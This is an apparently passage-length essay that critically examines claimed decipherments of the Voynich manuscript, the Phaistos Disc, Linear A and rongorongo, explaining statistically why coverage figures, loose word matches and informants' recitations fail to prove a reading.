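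A colleague who spoke Hebrew could not turn the deciphered opening into coherent English, so Hauer and Kondrak corrected some spellings and put it through Google Translate. The result was "She made recommendations to the priest, man of the house and me and people." They claimed only to have identified the book's language and code, not to have read it. Rozanova and Temerev later included Hebrew without vowels among the languages they tried in a search for a simpler cipher. The search recovered between 74 and 93 per cent of the key for Latin text they had enciphered themselves. Hebrew and the other languages fit the Voynich text no better than they fit random text with the same short-range patterns. This is evidence against Hebrew in a cipher that keeps the letters in order, but not against Hebrew with scrambled letters. The objection to the Hebrew reading therefore remains that its method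 allows too many possible interpretations.

In September 2017, the history researcher Nicholas Gibbs argued in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the manuscript was a guide to health and that each sign was an abbreviated Latin word. According to Hot Air's *Has the Voynich manuscript really been solved?* (2017), he published two decoded lines. Lisa Fagin Davis, a specialist in medieval manuscripts, said the Latin in them was ungrammatical and did not make sense.

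His rule has a more basic problem. Rozanova and Temerev found about 25 signs in regular use across some 141,000 positions in the text. If each sign stood for one word, the book would use only a few dozen different words. For a larger vocabulary, a sign has to abbreviate many different words, and the reader has to decide which one is meant each time.

In 2017 *The Voynich Manuscript is Written in Natural Language* proposed that the language was Pahlavi, a form of Persian. Two years later Gerard Cheshire of the University of Bristol announced in the journal *Romance Studies* that it was "proto-Romance", a spoken ancestor of French, Spanish and Italian, and that he had worked this out in two weeks. By his account no other text in the language survived, so none could contradict him, and he could look for similar words in any Romance language. The university publicised the claim but removed the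 announcement from its website within days, after linguists and medievalists objected.

According to Nick Pelling's blog Cipher Mysteries, Domingo Delgado had decided by 2019 that Leon Battista Alberti wrote the Voynich manuscript, and later became completely sure that Federico da Montefeltro, the ruler of Urbino, had paid for it. Delgado thought the text mentioned a carpet of roses and connected this with a flower festival in the Umbrian town of Spello. Pelling points out that the first record of flowers in the streets there dates from 1831.

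### A glossary that covers 87.8 per cent of the words

In March 2026 a claimant writing as scott-schechter announced that the manuscript was a pharmaceutical manual in Latin and Occitan, the language of southern France. He attributed it to a Jewish apothecary trained in the medical tradition of Montpellier. His evidence was a glossary of 3,648 entries that "decodes" 87.8 per cent of the book's 37,886 words and 2.1 per cent of random input, and he emphasized this 42-to-1 ratio. He published the program so that anyone could run it.

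The figures may well be accurate, but they would be much the same for a glossary with every meaning wrong, so they are not a good test of the meanings.

Most words in any long text are repeats. Forum members who answered a similar claim in *The Voynich Manuscript is NOT a cipher* (2026) put the number of different words in the manuscript at about 8,000. Suppose that someone lists the 3,648 commonest and writes a Latin word beside each, chosen with a pin. About 4,350 forms are left over. By Rozanova and Temerev's count, some 70 per cent of the forms occur only once, so the list has room for every form that occurs twice or more, and each form left over accounts for a single word of text. The share of the text that the list covers is

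1 − (8,000 − 3,648) / 37,886 = 88.5 per cent

That is slightly more than scott-schechter's glossary achieves. The sum assumes that each entry covers one form. If an entry can also match variants, a high score is even easier to reach.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the entries mean. Someone could shuffle the right-hand column of the glossary, so that the Voynich word translated as "oil" meant "harm" and the one translated as "harm" meant "root", and the program would still find 87.8 per cent of the words. Coverage measures how much of the vocabulary the glossary's maker has written down, so it provides no feedback on the reading.

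The comparison with random input has the same defect. A random string of signs is hardly ever a Voynich word, so it will seldom match a list of Voynich words, whatever meanings the list gives them. The ratio of 42 to 1 shows only that the entries come from the manuscript, which was not in dispute. A useful comparison would keep the words and shuffle their meanings. Readers of Latin would see passages decoded with the real glossary and with the shuffled one, without knowing which was which, and try to pick out those that made sense.

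The claimant himself writes that the decoded text reads as "fragmented word salad" and that the order in which to read each page remains unsolved. He adds that coherent statements appear when words are picked at random by grammatical category and put together. A page averages about 170 words, and the person who puts them together can choose which to join, as Newbold did with letters.

His other evidence also comes from the glossary. He reports 18 correctly conjugated forms of the Latin verb *nocere*, "to harm", but whoever writes the Latin column of a glossary also writes the conjugations. He found none of 117 Christian terms in the decoded text, which is what would happen if the glossary contained none. The decoded vocabulary follows Zipf's law, a regular relation between a word's frequency and its frequency rank. But the Voynich words already have a very uneven distribution of this kind,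 and replacing each with a Latin word largely preserves it.

If each Voynich word stood for one Latin word, the manuscript would also preserve the links between neighbouring Latin words. In the Latin prose that Rozanova and Temerev measured, those links account for 2 to 4 per cent of the uncertainty about the next word, compared with 0.8 per cent in the manuscript. The missing word order that the claimant hopes to recover is therefore also absent from the Voynich text.

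The glossary also gives no sign values that would carry over to new words, so it cannot help with reading the 12 per cent of the manuscript it does not cover.

Rival claimants have reported similar successes with incompatible readings. *Decoding the Voynich Manuscript* (amilppc@gmail.com, 2025) claims to find a Latin text on alchemy and ritual, with a glossary for about 95 per cent of it. *VOYNICH MANUSCRIPT DECRYPTED* (Mati83moni) claims to find a Venetian pharmaceutical manual with "99.8% confidence" and counts 6,421 occurrences of a word meaning "then", which would be about one word in six. The fifty most common forms make up only a third of the text, so this "word" must include many different forms. The claimant in the January 2026 discussion invited critics to ask ChatGPT for a dictionary of 12,000 entries that covered 99.67 per cent of the text. That would be about 4,000 more entries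 than the manuscript has distinct words.

### Davis's criteria

In a 2020 article for the journal *Manuscripts*, Lisa Fagin Davis set out what a solution would have to achieve. Torsten (2020), in *What Will It Take to Solve the Voynich Manuscript?*, quotes her central requirement, a reading that "makes sense semantically, chronologically, and logically". The reading must also agree with the scientific evidence and with the physical book, including how its sheets are folded and sewn. In the discussion that followed, Davis added that a solution must be repeatable. She thinks it will take a team, since nobody is an expert in everything the manuscript involves.

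Newbold's reading conflicts with the chronology, and Gibbs's two lines do not make sense. Repeatability alone is a weak test. Everyone who runs scott-schechter's program gets the same output because it looks words up in the same list, and Newbold's readings would also have been repeatable if he had published a table of them. Robinson's criterion is stricter, since it requires other people to read new text consistently. A participant in the 2020 forum thread *How do you know when an encrypted book is solved?* warned against any "creative phase" in which the decipherer chooses letters until a word appears.

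Torsten objected that Davis assumed the manuscript contains a language. He co-wrote a paper on how a scribe could have generated such text by copying earlier words and altering them, and if that happened, there is nothing to read. Davis replied that her point did not depend on that assumption, because a solution has to make sense "whether it results in legible text or not". An explanation of how someone produced a meaningless text could therefore meet her criteria if it accounted for the evidence and other people could repeat it.

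### The Naibbe cipher

In a paper published in *Cryptologia* in November 2025, the science journalist Michael Greshko asked whether somebody with fifteenth-century materials could have turned Latin or Italian into text like that of the Voynich manuscript. He built a cipher that does so and named it Naibbe, after an Italian card game of the period. He did not try to read the manuscript itself.

The scribe first throws a die to break the message into pieces of one or two letters. Live Science's *Mysterious Voynich manuscript may be a cipher, a new study suggests* gives the example of the Italian *gatto*, "cat", which is split into *g*, *at* and *to*. Each piece becomes one Voynich-like word. For each letter, the scribe draws a playing card to choose one of six tables, which supplies a group of signs. A single letter can thus take six forms, and a pair 36. According to the abstract in Schneier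 on Security's *Substitution Cipher Based on The Voynich Manuscript* (2025), someone with the tables can still recover the message, and the output reproduces many of the manuscript's statistical properties.

Rozanova and Temerev rebuilt the cipher from Greshko's tables, encrypted Latin with it and ran their tests on the result. They also tested the output of a program that produces meaningless text by Torsten's method of copying and altering. Both texts came close to the manuscript in how predictable each sign is from the one before and in how little each word depends on its neighbour, but neither matched it in every respect. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each text covered by its 3,648 most common words.

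| Text of 32,747 words | Different words | Share of these that occur once | Link between last sign and next first sign, in bits | Covered by 3,648 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voynich manuscript | 7,022 | 70% | 0.197 | 90% |
| Latin in the Naibbe cipher | 5,200–5,500 | 41–42% | 0.006 | 94–95% |
| Meaningless copied text | 5,000–7,100 | 59–60% | 0.006–0.009 | 90–96% |
| Latin narrative | 8,084 | 59% | 0.033 | 86% |

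The Naibbe row is a problem for anyone who relies on a glossary. The Latin underneath is known, and each "word" of the cipher stands for one or two of its letters. A glossary that gave every cipher word a Latin meaning would be entirely wrong, yet it would cover more of the text than scott-schechter's covers of the manuscript. A glossary for the meaningless text would cover as much or more.

Greshko acknowledged the limits of his work. The Debrief's *Voynich Manuscript Breakthrough?* quotes him saying that the cipher "fails in several major ways", and Shaw (2026), in *Can a new cipher help to explain the mysterious Voynich Manuscript?*, reports his view that the cipher cannot be exactly how the scribes worked and does not prove that the text has meaning. His paper says that the cipher does not reliably produce the manuscript's variety of rare words, which Rozanova and Temerev's figure of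 41 per cent against 70 confirms. Posting as magnesium (2025) in *Naibbe cipher paper* on the Voynich Ninja forum, he wrote of the manuscript that "if it's a cipher—and it may not be!", the method must be unusual.

Because Greshko published a procedure and said which features of the manuscript it should reproduce, other people could find out where it fell short. Anyone who proposes a cipher of this type now has to explain why the end of one Voynich word affects the beginning of the next, an effect that is barely present in Naibbe text.

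### The forum's "Slop Bucket"

By March 2026, the moderators of the Voynich Ninja forum had added a subsection called "The Slop Bucket" to its theories and solutions section, for solutions they judged to be the work of AI. Two of the solutions with threads there are *The Voynich Manuscript (MS 408) Decoded* (Aranyics, 2026), which explains the book as an index to the Latin Bible, and *BEYOND AI* (Aryanath, 2026). Aryanath promised a "genuine" human decipherment, free of the AI-generated claims that researchers now receive every day. He said he had applied a secret language learned in childhood, measured his accuracy at 91 per cent and found a recipe for an elixir that lengthens life five to ten times, all with "zero room for doubt". A moderator banned the account the same day for using AI assistance against the forum's rules and lying about it.

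## Rival readings of the Phaistos Disc and Linear A

The Phaistos Disc has only 61 groups of signs, and people have claimed to read them in at least ten languages. Duhoux lists Basque, Chinese, Dravidian, Greek, Hittite, Luwian (a relative of Hittite from Bronze Age Turkey), "Pelasgian", Semitic, Slavic and Sumerian. Other claimants see a calendar, a board game or a theorem in geometry. John Chadwick, who worked with Ventris on Linear B, asked in print that people not send him their solutions.

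Duhoux remarks that if one of these readings is correct, all the others are wrong. Even claimants who agree on the language give incompatible readings. The table shows how three of them read the first three groups on side A. All three claimants read from the rim towards the centre.

| Reading | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | How the translation begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Hempl, 1911, Greek | a-po-su-la-r | ke-si-po | e-pe-t | "Lo, Xipho the prophetess dedicates spoils" |
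| Jean Faucounau, from 1975, Greek | ka-s-r-ko-syo | pa-yi-s | a-ri-o | "Arion, the son of Argos, is without equal" |
| Winfried Achterberg and colleagues, 2004, Luwian | a-tu-mi-SARU-sa-ti | pa-ya-tu | u-na-sa-ti | "In Mesara is Phaistos. To Nestor" |

In the Luwian reading, SARU is a word sign and *ti* is the value of a short stroke under the last sign of some groups. The three groups contain ten different signs. No sign has the same value in all three readings, and only two have the same value in two of the readings. Hempl and Faucounau both read the text as Greek, but Hempl's reading mentions a prophetess and Faucounau's a warrior.

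### Duhoux's criteria and Faucounau's hymn

Faucounau believed that seafarers from the Cyclades, the islands north of Crete, wrote the Disc in "proto-Ionic", an early form of Greek, as a hymn to the dead hero Arion. In his 1999 book he called his table of sign values complete and definitive, except for one sign. He offered some 30 proofs and considered most of them decisive on their own. Duhoux began his review of the book with seven tests for any reading of the Disc, most of which people can check without knowing what the text means. He argued that a decipherment that fails on a settled point has little chance of acceptance.

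A decipherer needs an established text, but many have relied on a drawing that Evans published in 1909, which shows five dots at the start of one face and four at the start of the other. The Disc has five on both. The drawing misled even the careful Kober, who, as Palaima recounts, wondered whether the dots numbered the fourth and fifth sides of a series, so that three more inscribed surfaces might once have existed. Faucounau reproduced the same drawing, and Paul Faure added signs to the text to get the words he wanted.

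The direction of writing is also settled. Overlaps between some of the stamped signs show that the maker worked from the rim inwards. Faucounau read the disc in that direction, but Georgiev, Gordon and at least three other claimants read it outwards.

The number of different signs in a text limits what kind of script it can be. For a text as long as the Disc, Duhoux expects 20 to 30 signs in a Western alphabet, about 40 in the Cypriot syllabary, about 50 in Linear B, about 60 in Sumerian cuneiform and about 145 in Chinese. The Disc has 45, which suggests a syllabary and is evidence against readings that treat every sign as an idea. Such readings also leave the decipherer to supply the grammar. The linguist Mark Newbrook makes this second point about Roberta Rio's reading in Skeptical Humanities' *Non-standard Linguistics (new series) 2 The Phaistos Disk Re-visited*. Rio gives the signs meanings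 without naming a language, so she must have supplied the grammar of the translated sentences herself.

Faucounau proposed an odd syllabary. It includes signs for single consonants such as *s* and *r*, which neither Linear B nor the Cypriot syllabary has. Nine of his 43 values are syllables with consonant clusters, such as *kri*, *pro* and *tmae*. The Cypriot syllabary has two such signs out of 56, and Linear B, according to Duhoux, has none.

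Duhoux's fourth test concerns the decipherer's technique. Many decipherers use acrophony, in which a picture stands for the first sound of the name of the thing it shows, so a drawing of a dog would be *d* or *do*. This lets them choose both what each sign shows and which language names it. People disagree, for example, about whether one of the most common signs on the Disc is a helmet or a breast. Gordon and Simon Davis, who published readings of the Disc and of Linear A, both relied on acrophony. Georgiev added another choice by taking sound values from similar-looking signs in Luwian hieroglyphs and Linear B.

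Duhoux argues that a decipherment must propose a plausible language, and he considers Chinese very unlikely. Greek is the most popular choice, and he would have been happy to see it confirmed, but the structure of the text is evidence against it. Some sign groups share a core and differ at the beginning or end, as if they had prefixes and suffixes. Duhoux counted 15 such prefixes and 8 suffixes on the Disc. He found 17 prefixes and 12 suffixes in Linear A texts of the same length, but only one or two prefixes and four to nine suffixes in Greek texts in Linear B. The Disc also resembles Linear A in how often it doubles a sign.

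These counts are small, and they depend on decisions about what counts as a prefix. In 1940 the young Ventris used the same feature to reach the opposite conclusion, that the Disc was not in Minoan. He found four times as many prefixes as suffixes on the Disc and thought that no Minoan inscription had any prefixes. At that time "Minoan" included the Linear B tablets, which record Greek. Ventris could have removed the mismatch by reading the Disc outwards, as Evans did, since that turns every prefix into a suffix. Palaima credits him with integrity for not doing so.

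A decipherment should also be coherent and make sense. Duhoux calls Davis's result virtual gibberish. According to a reader's comment on Language Log, Chadwick quoted a Semitic reading that included the line "supreme – of the eggs the white". The decipherer had apologised for not being an expert in Semitic languages, but Chadwick thought anyone could suspect a mistake without the apology. Faucounau's text reads more smoothly, but his spelling is inconsistent. In his reading, the final *s* of *dærios* has its own sign, but he supplies the *s* himself when he reads *a-a-mo* as *ahamos*.

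The last test is whether the Disc's text is long enough to support a reading. Faucounau estimated that the full script had 88 or 95 signs, while Duhoux estimated 60. With Faucounau's estimates and Barber's figure for redundancy, the unicity distance is about 190 or 210 signs, and the Disc has 241. If Faucounau was right about the size of the script, the text is barely long enough to support any reading, including his own.

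### Why thirty proofs can amount to one

Suppose that a correct reading produces a certain kind of agreement 90 per cent of the time and a wrong reading does so 30 per cent of the time. One such agreement triples the odds that the reading is right. Thirty would multiply the odds by 3^30, or about 200 trillion, which is enough to justify certainty, but only if they were independent, meaning that each could have failed while the others held.

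Agreements that come from the same free choice do not meet this condition. A person who decides that the text is Greek and then picks sign values to produce Greek words will find Greek endings, a Greek name and a theme that suits a Greek poem. These would appear even if the reading were wrong, so finding more of them does not make it more likely to be correct.

Faucounau had a lot of freedom in assigning 43 values to a text with only 53 different groups of signs. Nine signs on the Disc occur once and eight occur twice, so nothing in the rest of the text can test many of the values he picked for them. He read the sign that looks like a small axe, which occurs once, as *tmae*, a syllable few Greek words contain, and this gave him the verb he translated as "has distributed".

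Faucounau also argued that his cluster syllables explained why so many signs on the Disc are rare. But Duhoux's passage from the Idalium tablet has just as many signs that occur once, and it is written in the Cypriot syllabary, which has almost no clusters. Faucounau's critics would therefore also expect the Disc to have many rare signs.

### The forgery dispute

In 2008, a hundred years after the discovery, Jerome Eisenberg, the editor of the archaeology magazine *Minerva*, argued that nobody can read the Disc because its discoverer, Luigi Pernier, had it made. He suggested that Pernier envied the spectacular finds of Evans at Knossos and Federico Halbherr at Gortyn. In a follow-up, *The Phaistos Disk* (2008), Eisenberg added that Pernier may have wanted to impress the dig's sponsors. His main evidence was that the signs seem to copy objects from different places and periods. One sign resembles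 shields on an Egyptian relief of the battle of Kadesh, and another resembles a leatherworker's tool on a Greek vase from the sixth century BC.

Several scholars found Eisenberg's case for forgery persuasive. Michael Coe, an expert on the Maya script, put the probability of a forgery at 95 per cent, and Palaima thought forgery likely. Louis Godart, who had written a book on the Disc, found it hard to contest its authenticity but called Eisenberg's arguments sound.

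Eisenberg's comparisons have the same weakness as acrophony. The signs show common things such as heads, tools, plants and animals, and anyone who searches the art of several civilisations will find something similar to most of them. He also took both the absence and the presence of ancient parallels as evidence of forgery. He had originally written that no ancient script used a single breast as a sign. When a correspondent pointed out an Egyptian hieroglyph of one, he listed it as a possible source for the forger, who would have turned it upside down. He had also objected that two signs had too many dots for small ancient signs. The same correspondent named Minoan signs with many dots, and Eisenberg replied that Pernier could have known them from a book by Evans. That book appeared in 1909, the year after Pernier found the Disc, though Pernier might have seen the objects themselves.

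The Italian archaeologist La Rosa (2009), in *Il disco di Festòs*, used Pernier's excavation daybooks to answer the charge of forgery. He argued that the time and circumstances of the find, Pernier's first notes and the characters of the people involved rule it out. The daybooks are good evidence against a casual accusation, but they cannot fully clear Pernier, because he wrote them. The linguist Poser (2008), in *Re: Phaistos disk forgery?*, had already pointed out that the evidence for where the Disc lay depends entirely on Pernier's word.

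Later finds are stronger evidence that the Disc is genuine, because Pernier had no control over them and a forger in 1908 could not have copied them. In 1926, archaeologists found a gold ring near Knossos with a Linear A inscription in a spiral. Excavators at Phaistos found a clay sealing in 1955 with a design very similar to the Disc's comb-shaped sign, and a bowl in 1965 with a practically identical mark. Most archaeologists accept the Disc as genuine. A thermoluminescence test, which measures how long ago clay was fired, could provide independent confirmation, but nobody has published one.

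### What scholars know about Linear A

Linear A is a different case because scholars can understand much of it without knowing the language. The numerals are clear, and specialists have proposed values for the fractions. Many signs stand for goods, such as figs, olives, wine, wheat, sheep, cloth and pots, and Linear B has similar signs for many of them. A typical tablet is a list. One from Hagia Triada, near Phaistos, records wine under the heading KA-U-DE-TA, followed by six names with amounts, then the word KU-RO and a final number.

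KU-RO almost certainly means "total". It stands at the end of lists, and the number after it is usually the sum, or nearly the sum, of the numbers above. Researchers can therefore check this reading by arithmetic, whatever language the scribe spoke. Duhoux points out that the corresponding word in Linear B is *to-so*, a Greek word, which is one reason to doubt that Linear A is Greek.

The sounds of Linear A are less certain than its numbers. Scholars give Linear A signs the sound values of the Linear B signs that look like them. Salgarella and Petrakis (2025), in *The Wor(l)ds of Linear A*, explain that one important support for this practice is that some signs have the same shape and value in Linear B and the later Cypriot syllabary. Neither script descends directly from the other, so the shared values probably go back to an older script. Such evidence supports 23 values by one recent count,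 with two more possible, and 32 by another. The values of the other shared signs depend on resemblance alone.

Linear A's spelling rules are also uncertain. Linear B scribes left out many consonants at the ends of syllables and used one set of signs for both *l* and *r*. Linear A scribes may have followed some or all of these rules, so KU-RO could stand for *kuro*, *kulo*, *kuros* or *gullon*.

### Gordon's Semitic reading

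Cyrus Gordon, an American scholar of Semitic languages, began to read Linear A in December 1956, when he received Ventris and Chadwick's book of Linear B texts. Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*, written by one of his former students, describes how he worked. Ventris and Chadwick had already noticed four Linear A words next to drawings of pots. Gordon matched *su-pu* with Hebrew and Ugaritic *sp*, *ka-ro-pa* with Akkadian *karpu*, *su-pa-ra* with *spl*, and *qa-pa* with Akkadian *kappu*. (Akkadian was the language of Babylonia and Assyria, and Ugaritic the language of a port on the Syrian coast.) He read KU-RO as Semitic *kull*, "all". He later found *ya-ne* on a storage jar from Knossos and compared it with Hebrew *yayin*, "wine".

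Gordon announced the reading in 1957 in the journal *Antiquity*. Pope (1958), in *On the Language of Linear A*, pointed out several mistakes. Gordon had translated *apu* as "bakers", but the tablet has *adu*. He had translated *adu sisi* as "owners of horses", but the repeated sign that he read as *si* is usually *pi*, and on these tablets it is an abbreviation in the headings of lists of men. He had taken *ku-pa-nu* for a personal name and *ku-pa-na-tu* for a word meaning "harness", although the two look like forms of one word.

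Pope thought that Gordon might be wrong in detail and right in general, so he looked for evidence of grammar. On five tablets *ku-pa-nu* stands before the number one. On a sixth it stands before a larger number, but Pope thought that number counted the goods in the heading. *Ku-pa-na-tu* occurs twice, both times before a number larger than one. The two forms could be a singular and a plural, like Akkadian *hazannu*, "mayor", and *hazannatu*, "mayors". This is a better kind of evidence than a similar-sounding word, because the numerals indicate whether a form should be singular or plural, independently of any Semitic parallel. But it rests on one pair of words and a weaker second pair, and Pope could not explain three other sets of endings as Semitic.

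He also thought he might have found the word for "and". On two tablets the second word of each double entry begins with a sign read as *u*, and "and" is *u* in Akkadian and *w-* in Hebrew. A colleague warned him that "and" is also *ve* in Turkish and *wa* in Old Iranian, neither of which is Semitic. Pope concluded that there was a case for Semitic but that nobody could yet say more.

Gordon said more in *Evidence for the Minoan Language* (1966), which at least eleven journals reviewed. The Biblical Archaeology Society article acknowledges that most scholars have not accepted his reading and attributes this to a prejudice that Semitic speakers were people of the desert, not the sea. Some critics may have held that prejudice, but Pope took the hypothesis seriously and objected to misread signs and to how little the matches proved.

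Georgiev instead argued that the Linear A inscriptions record two languages. That is possible, but it makes a reading easier to fit. Trying a second language on the whole corpus adds very little freedom, but choosing between the two languages separately for each word adds more with every word, so the freedom grows with the length of the text. Emmett Bennett, whose work on sign variants had helped Ventris, reviewed the Linear A books of Gordon, Davis and Georgiev. Specialists have accepted none of the three readings, which conflict with one another, as those of the Disc do, so at least two are wrong.

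### How easily short words match

English also has a good match for KU-RO. Linear B spelling uses the same signs for *g* and *k*, adds a vowel to a cluster such as *gr*, and drops a final *s*, so the English word *gross*, meaning a total before deductions, would become *ko-ro*. Semitic *kull*, with the common ending *-u*, would become *ku-ru*. Each spelling differs from KU-RO in one vowel. The English match is as close as Gordon's, but it is an accident, because English did not exist in the Bronze Age.

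Pope's figures allow a rough estimate of how often such accidents happen. He found that 16 per cent of the Hebrew words in a standard dictionary begin with *k*, *g* or *ch* and 9 per cent with *l* or *r*. If second consonants are distributed the same way, the chance that a random Hebrew word has the right consonants for KU-RO is 0.16 × 0.09, or about 1.4 per cent. This estimate ignores the vowels and any third consonant, as a loose comparison does.

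KU-RO, read as "total", is the most secure word in Linear A. If a language family has five words that could mean "total", such as "all", "whole" and "sum", the probability that at least one of them fits KU-RO by coincidence is about 7 per cent. For someone who tries ten families with similar sounds, the probability of at least one match is about 50 per cent.

A Linear A word is much easier to match with a Semitic root when its meaning is unknown. Pope's counts for Hebrew and Linear A imply that a random consonant from one falls in the same class as a random consonant from the other about 13 per cent of the time. About half the words on the Hagia Triada tablets have three syllables, and so usually three consonants. The chance that a given Hebrew root fits one of them is 0.13³, or about 0.2 per cent. A dictionary with 2,000 roots would offer about four candidates for each such word, and more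 than thirty for a word of two syllables. Pope warned that the Semitic dictionaries would probably contain "at least one match for almost any Minoan word", so he accepted only words whose context showed what they should mean.

Gordon's pot names are harder to explain by chance. Even if the Semitic languages had fifty words for vessels, each three-syllable word on the tablet would have only about an 11 per cent chance of matching one. Gordon and Pope found good matches for two of the three such words, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The match for *qa-pa* is weaker, because Gordon compared it with *kappu* and Pope with *quppu*, a different word meaning "box".

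But a real connection between the pot names does not make the language Semitic. People often borrow the name of a container along with the container, as English did with *carafe*, and words for wine also spread around the Mediterranean, as Latin *vinum* and Greek *oinos* show. Pope expected some of the Semitic words to prove correct, since Crete traded with the Near East, but he did not think this would settle what the language was.

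Critics have also cited chance matches as evidence against a correct decipherment, Ventris's reading of Linear B. In 1965 Douglas Young, who rejected Ventris's work, told a story about an Oxford scholar who wrote the names of the people at a college dinner in Linear B syllables and found that they all became Greek gods. Palaima thinks the story is invented. Young named neither the college nor the diners, and his own name becomes *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, which isn't the name of a god. Young was right that loose spelling rules can turn isolated words into almost anything. But a wrong value in Linear B would have produced nonsense across thousands of tablets, while Gordon had only a few words beside pictures and numbers to check his readings.

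### Too little text and no known language

Braović and colleagues classify Linear A as a mostly known script in an unknown language, and the Disc as an unknown script in an unknown language. They use a classification by Ignace Gelb and Robert Whiting, who thought that a text might be impossible to decipher if both its script and its language were unknown.

Readings of the Phaistos Disc and of Linear A need different kinds of evidence to test them. A reader of the Disc can choose nearly every sign value, and the text is too short to expose a bad choice. Another inscription in the same script would test every existing reading, and most would probably fail within a few words. Readers of Linear A have far less freedom because the Linear B sign values limit them, but they have no identified language to check a result against. A fluent Semitic or Luwian sentence on a tablet would be strong evidence,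 but the tablets are mostly lists of names and goods. Names are especially poor evidence because they need not mean anything in the writer's language.

More text would also help with Linear A, though less directly. Editors have added 107 inscriptions to the corpus since 1985, but Barber still thought it too small to prove a Semitic reading. In Semitic languages, a word's consonants carry its basic meaning, and the vowels between them carry much of its grammar. Each Linear A sign combines a consonant with a vowel, so a change in grammar can change every sign in a word, and a decipherer needs more examples to recognise that two words are related. This problem affects both Gordon's theory and the Semitic reading announced in 2026. Kober had found such relationships in Linear B before anyone knew its language, but Pope thought the Minoan scribes had left too little material to do the same for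 Linear A.

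## Readings of rongorongo, from informants to statistics

Rongorongo, the script of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), poses nearly the reverse problem to Linear A, which has approximate sound values but no known language to check them against. The rongorongo tablets probably record an older form of Rapanui, a Polynesian language that islanders still speak, and some of the texts are long. The computational linguist Richard Sproat, quoted in a Long Now Foundation article, calls the script "kind of a decipherer's dream". At least twenty people have announced decipherments since the 1930s, and specialists have accepted none of them.

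*The invention of writing on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)* (Ferrara, Tassoni and colleagues, 2024) counts 27 surviving rongorongo objects, all wooden and none still on the island. Together they carry about 15,000 legible signs. In 1864 the missionary Eugène Eyraud reported that the islanders had hundreds of inscribed tablets. But Peruvian slave raids and epidemics destroyed the island's society in those years, and by the end of the decade missionaries could find nobody on the island who could read one. Rapanui has also absorbed so much Tahitian since then that the modern language is an uncertain guide to whatever the tablets record.

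### Two men who recited the tablets

In 1868 converts on Easter Island sent the Bishop of Tahiti, Florentin-Étienne Jaussen, a long cord of human hair wound around a piece of carved wood. Jaussen realised that the carving was an inscription and asked a missionary on the island for more tablets and for people who could read them. The missionary sent a few tablets but no readers. Jaussen then found a labourer in Tahiti, Metoro Tau'a Ure, who came from Easter Island and was said to know the inscriptions by heart. Metoro chanted from four tablets while Jaussen took notes, from which he compiled a list of signs with meanings. Scholars at first hoped that the list would let them decipher the script.

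Jaussen's list explains five signs as *porcelaine*, which in French can mean a cowrie shell as well as porcelain. The Rapanui word he wrote beside it also means a cowrie shell. Critics have often faulted the list because the islanders had no porcelain, but they misunderstood the French word.

The tablets provided a better test of Metoro's chants. Rongorongo carvers turned the tablet upside down at the end of each line, so a reader has to do the same (Robinson 2002, *Silent letters from the past*). Several tablets share long passages, and where a passage breaks across two lines on one tablet but not on another, comparing them shows which way the lines run. Thomas Barthel, the German ethnologist who published the first full corpus in 1958, compared the chants with these passages and found that Metoro had read one side of the Keiti tablet forwards and the other backwards. The linguist Jacques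 Guy later found that Metoro had also read a lunar calendar on the Mamari tablet backwards and had missed the picture of the full moon in the middle of it.

William Thomson, paymaster of the American ship *Mohican*, found the other informant in December 1886. Ure Va'e Iko was an old man who had been steward to the last king who knew the script. He could not write, and he refused to read because the missionaries had forbidden it. Thomson cornered him at home on a stormy night, gave him rum and showed him photographs of Jaussen's tablets. Ure recited without hesitation.

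Thomson noticed that Ure's pace along the lines did not match the number of signs in them. He then swapped the photograph for one of a different tablet, and Ure carried on with the same story. When Thomson accused him of fraud, Ure answered that people had forgotten what the separate signs meant, but he recognised each tablet as a whole and knew its text. The last recitation, a love song, is also suspicious because it includes Tahitian phrases for "the French flag" and for giving money, which no tablet from before European contact could contain. Nearly thirty years later, other islanders laughed at it as a song that everyone knew.

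Jaussen could not read the signs, so he could not correct Metoro or tell a wrong chant from a right one. A second informant, reading the same tablet separately, could have exposed a wrong one. Metoro and Ure both happened to give readings of Mamari, the only tablet whose subject scholars now know. Metoro's chant went through its calendar in the wrong direction, and Ure's reading was the love song.

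Neither man was necessarily a fraud. *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* quotes the anthropologist Alfred Métraux, who concluded from the islanders' statements that a tablet could serve for many chants and that each sign prompted several sentences. If he was right, an honest, trained chanter could have recited different words from the same tablet on different days, so the recitations would not help to find sign values. Two of Ure's chants contain no Tahitian and may be genuinely old. A century later, one of them became the basis of the most famous decipherment.

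### From Peru to the Indus Valley

Alan Carroll, an Australian paediatrician, published a translation of the tablets in 1892. He believed a vanished people of the island, the "Long-Ears", had written them in a mixture of Quechua and other languages of Peru and Central America. He never published a method or any sound values, so nobody could apply his reading to another line. Because he assumed a mixture, he could also look for a word in another language when the first one lacked it. He published further notes until 1908 in the journal of an anthropological society he had founded.

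In 1932 the Hungarian Vilmos Hevesy, who published in French as Guillaume de Hevesy, paired similar signs from rongorongo and the Indus script, without offering a translation. The distinguished Sinologist Paul Pelliot presented the comparison to the French Academy of Inscriptions. The two scripts lie about 19,000 kilometres and 4,000 years apart, with nothing known in between. Scholars nevertheless took the idea seriously enough that a Franco-Belgian expedition went to Easter Island in 1934 partly to refute it. Métraux, who went with it, argued against the connection, but the anthropological journal *Man* was still publishing articles supporting it in 1938.

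Resemblances of this kind are easy to find. Barthel later listed about 600 rongorongo shapes, and the standard Indus list has 417, which makes about 250,000 possible pairs. If only one pair in 5,000 looked alike by chance, someone who compared them all would find about 50. The true rate may well be higher, because both scripts contain many human figures and simple geometric shapes. Some of de Hevesy's rongorongo signs were also spurious, and few readers could discover this because no complete corpus was in print until Barthel's.

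### Steven Fischer and the Santiago Staff

In the mid-1990s Steven Fischer, a linguist who directed an institute of Polynesian languages in Auckland, announced that he had deciphered rongorongo. His evidence came from the Santiago Staff, which is wooden, about 126 centimetres long, and carries the longest text in the script, some 2,320 signs. Unlike the tablets, it has vertical lines that divide the text into sections. Fischer noticed that the first sign of each section had a small extra sign attached, number 76 in Barthel's list, which he took for a phallus. He also noticed that almost all sections contained a multiple of three signs.

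He then turned to Ure's chant *Atua Matariri*. In most of its 48 verses, one being copulates with another and produces a third. Fischer concluded that the Staff followed the same formula: X copulated with Y, there issued forth Z. He translated his main example, a bird with a hand and sign 76 followed by a fish and a sun, as "All the birds copulated with the fish; there issued forth the sun."

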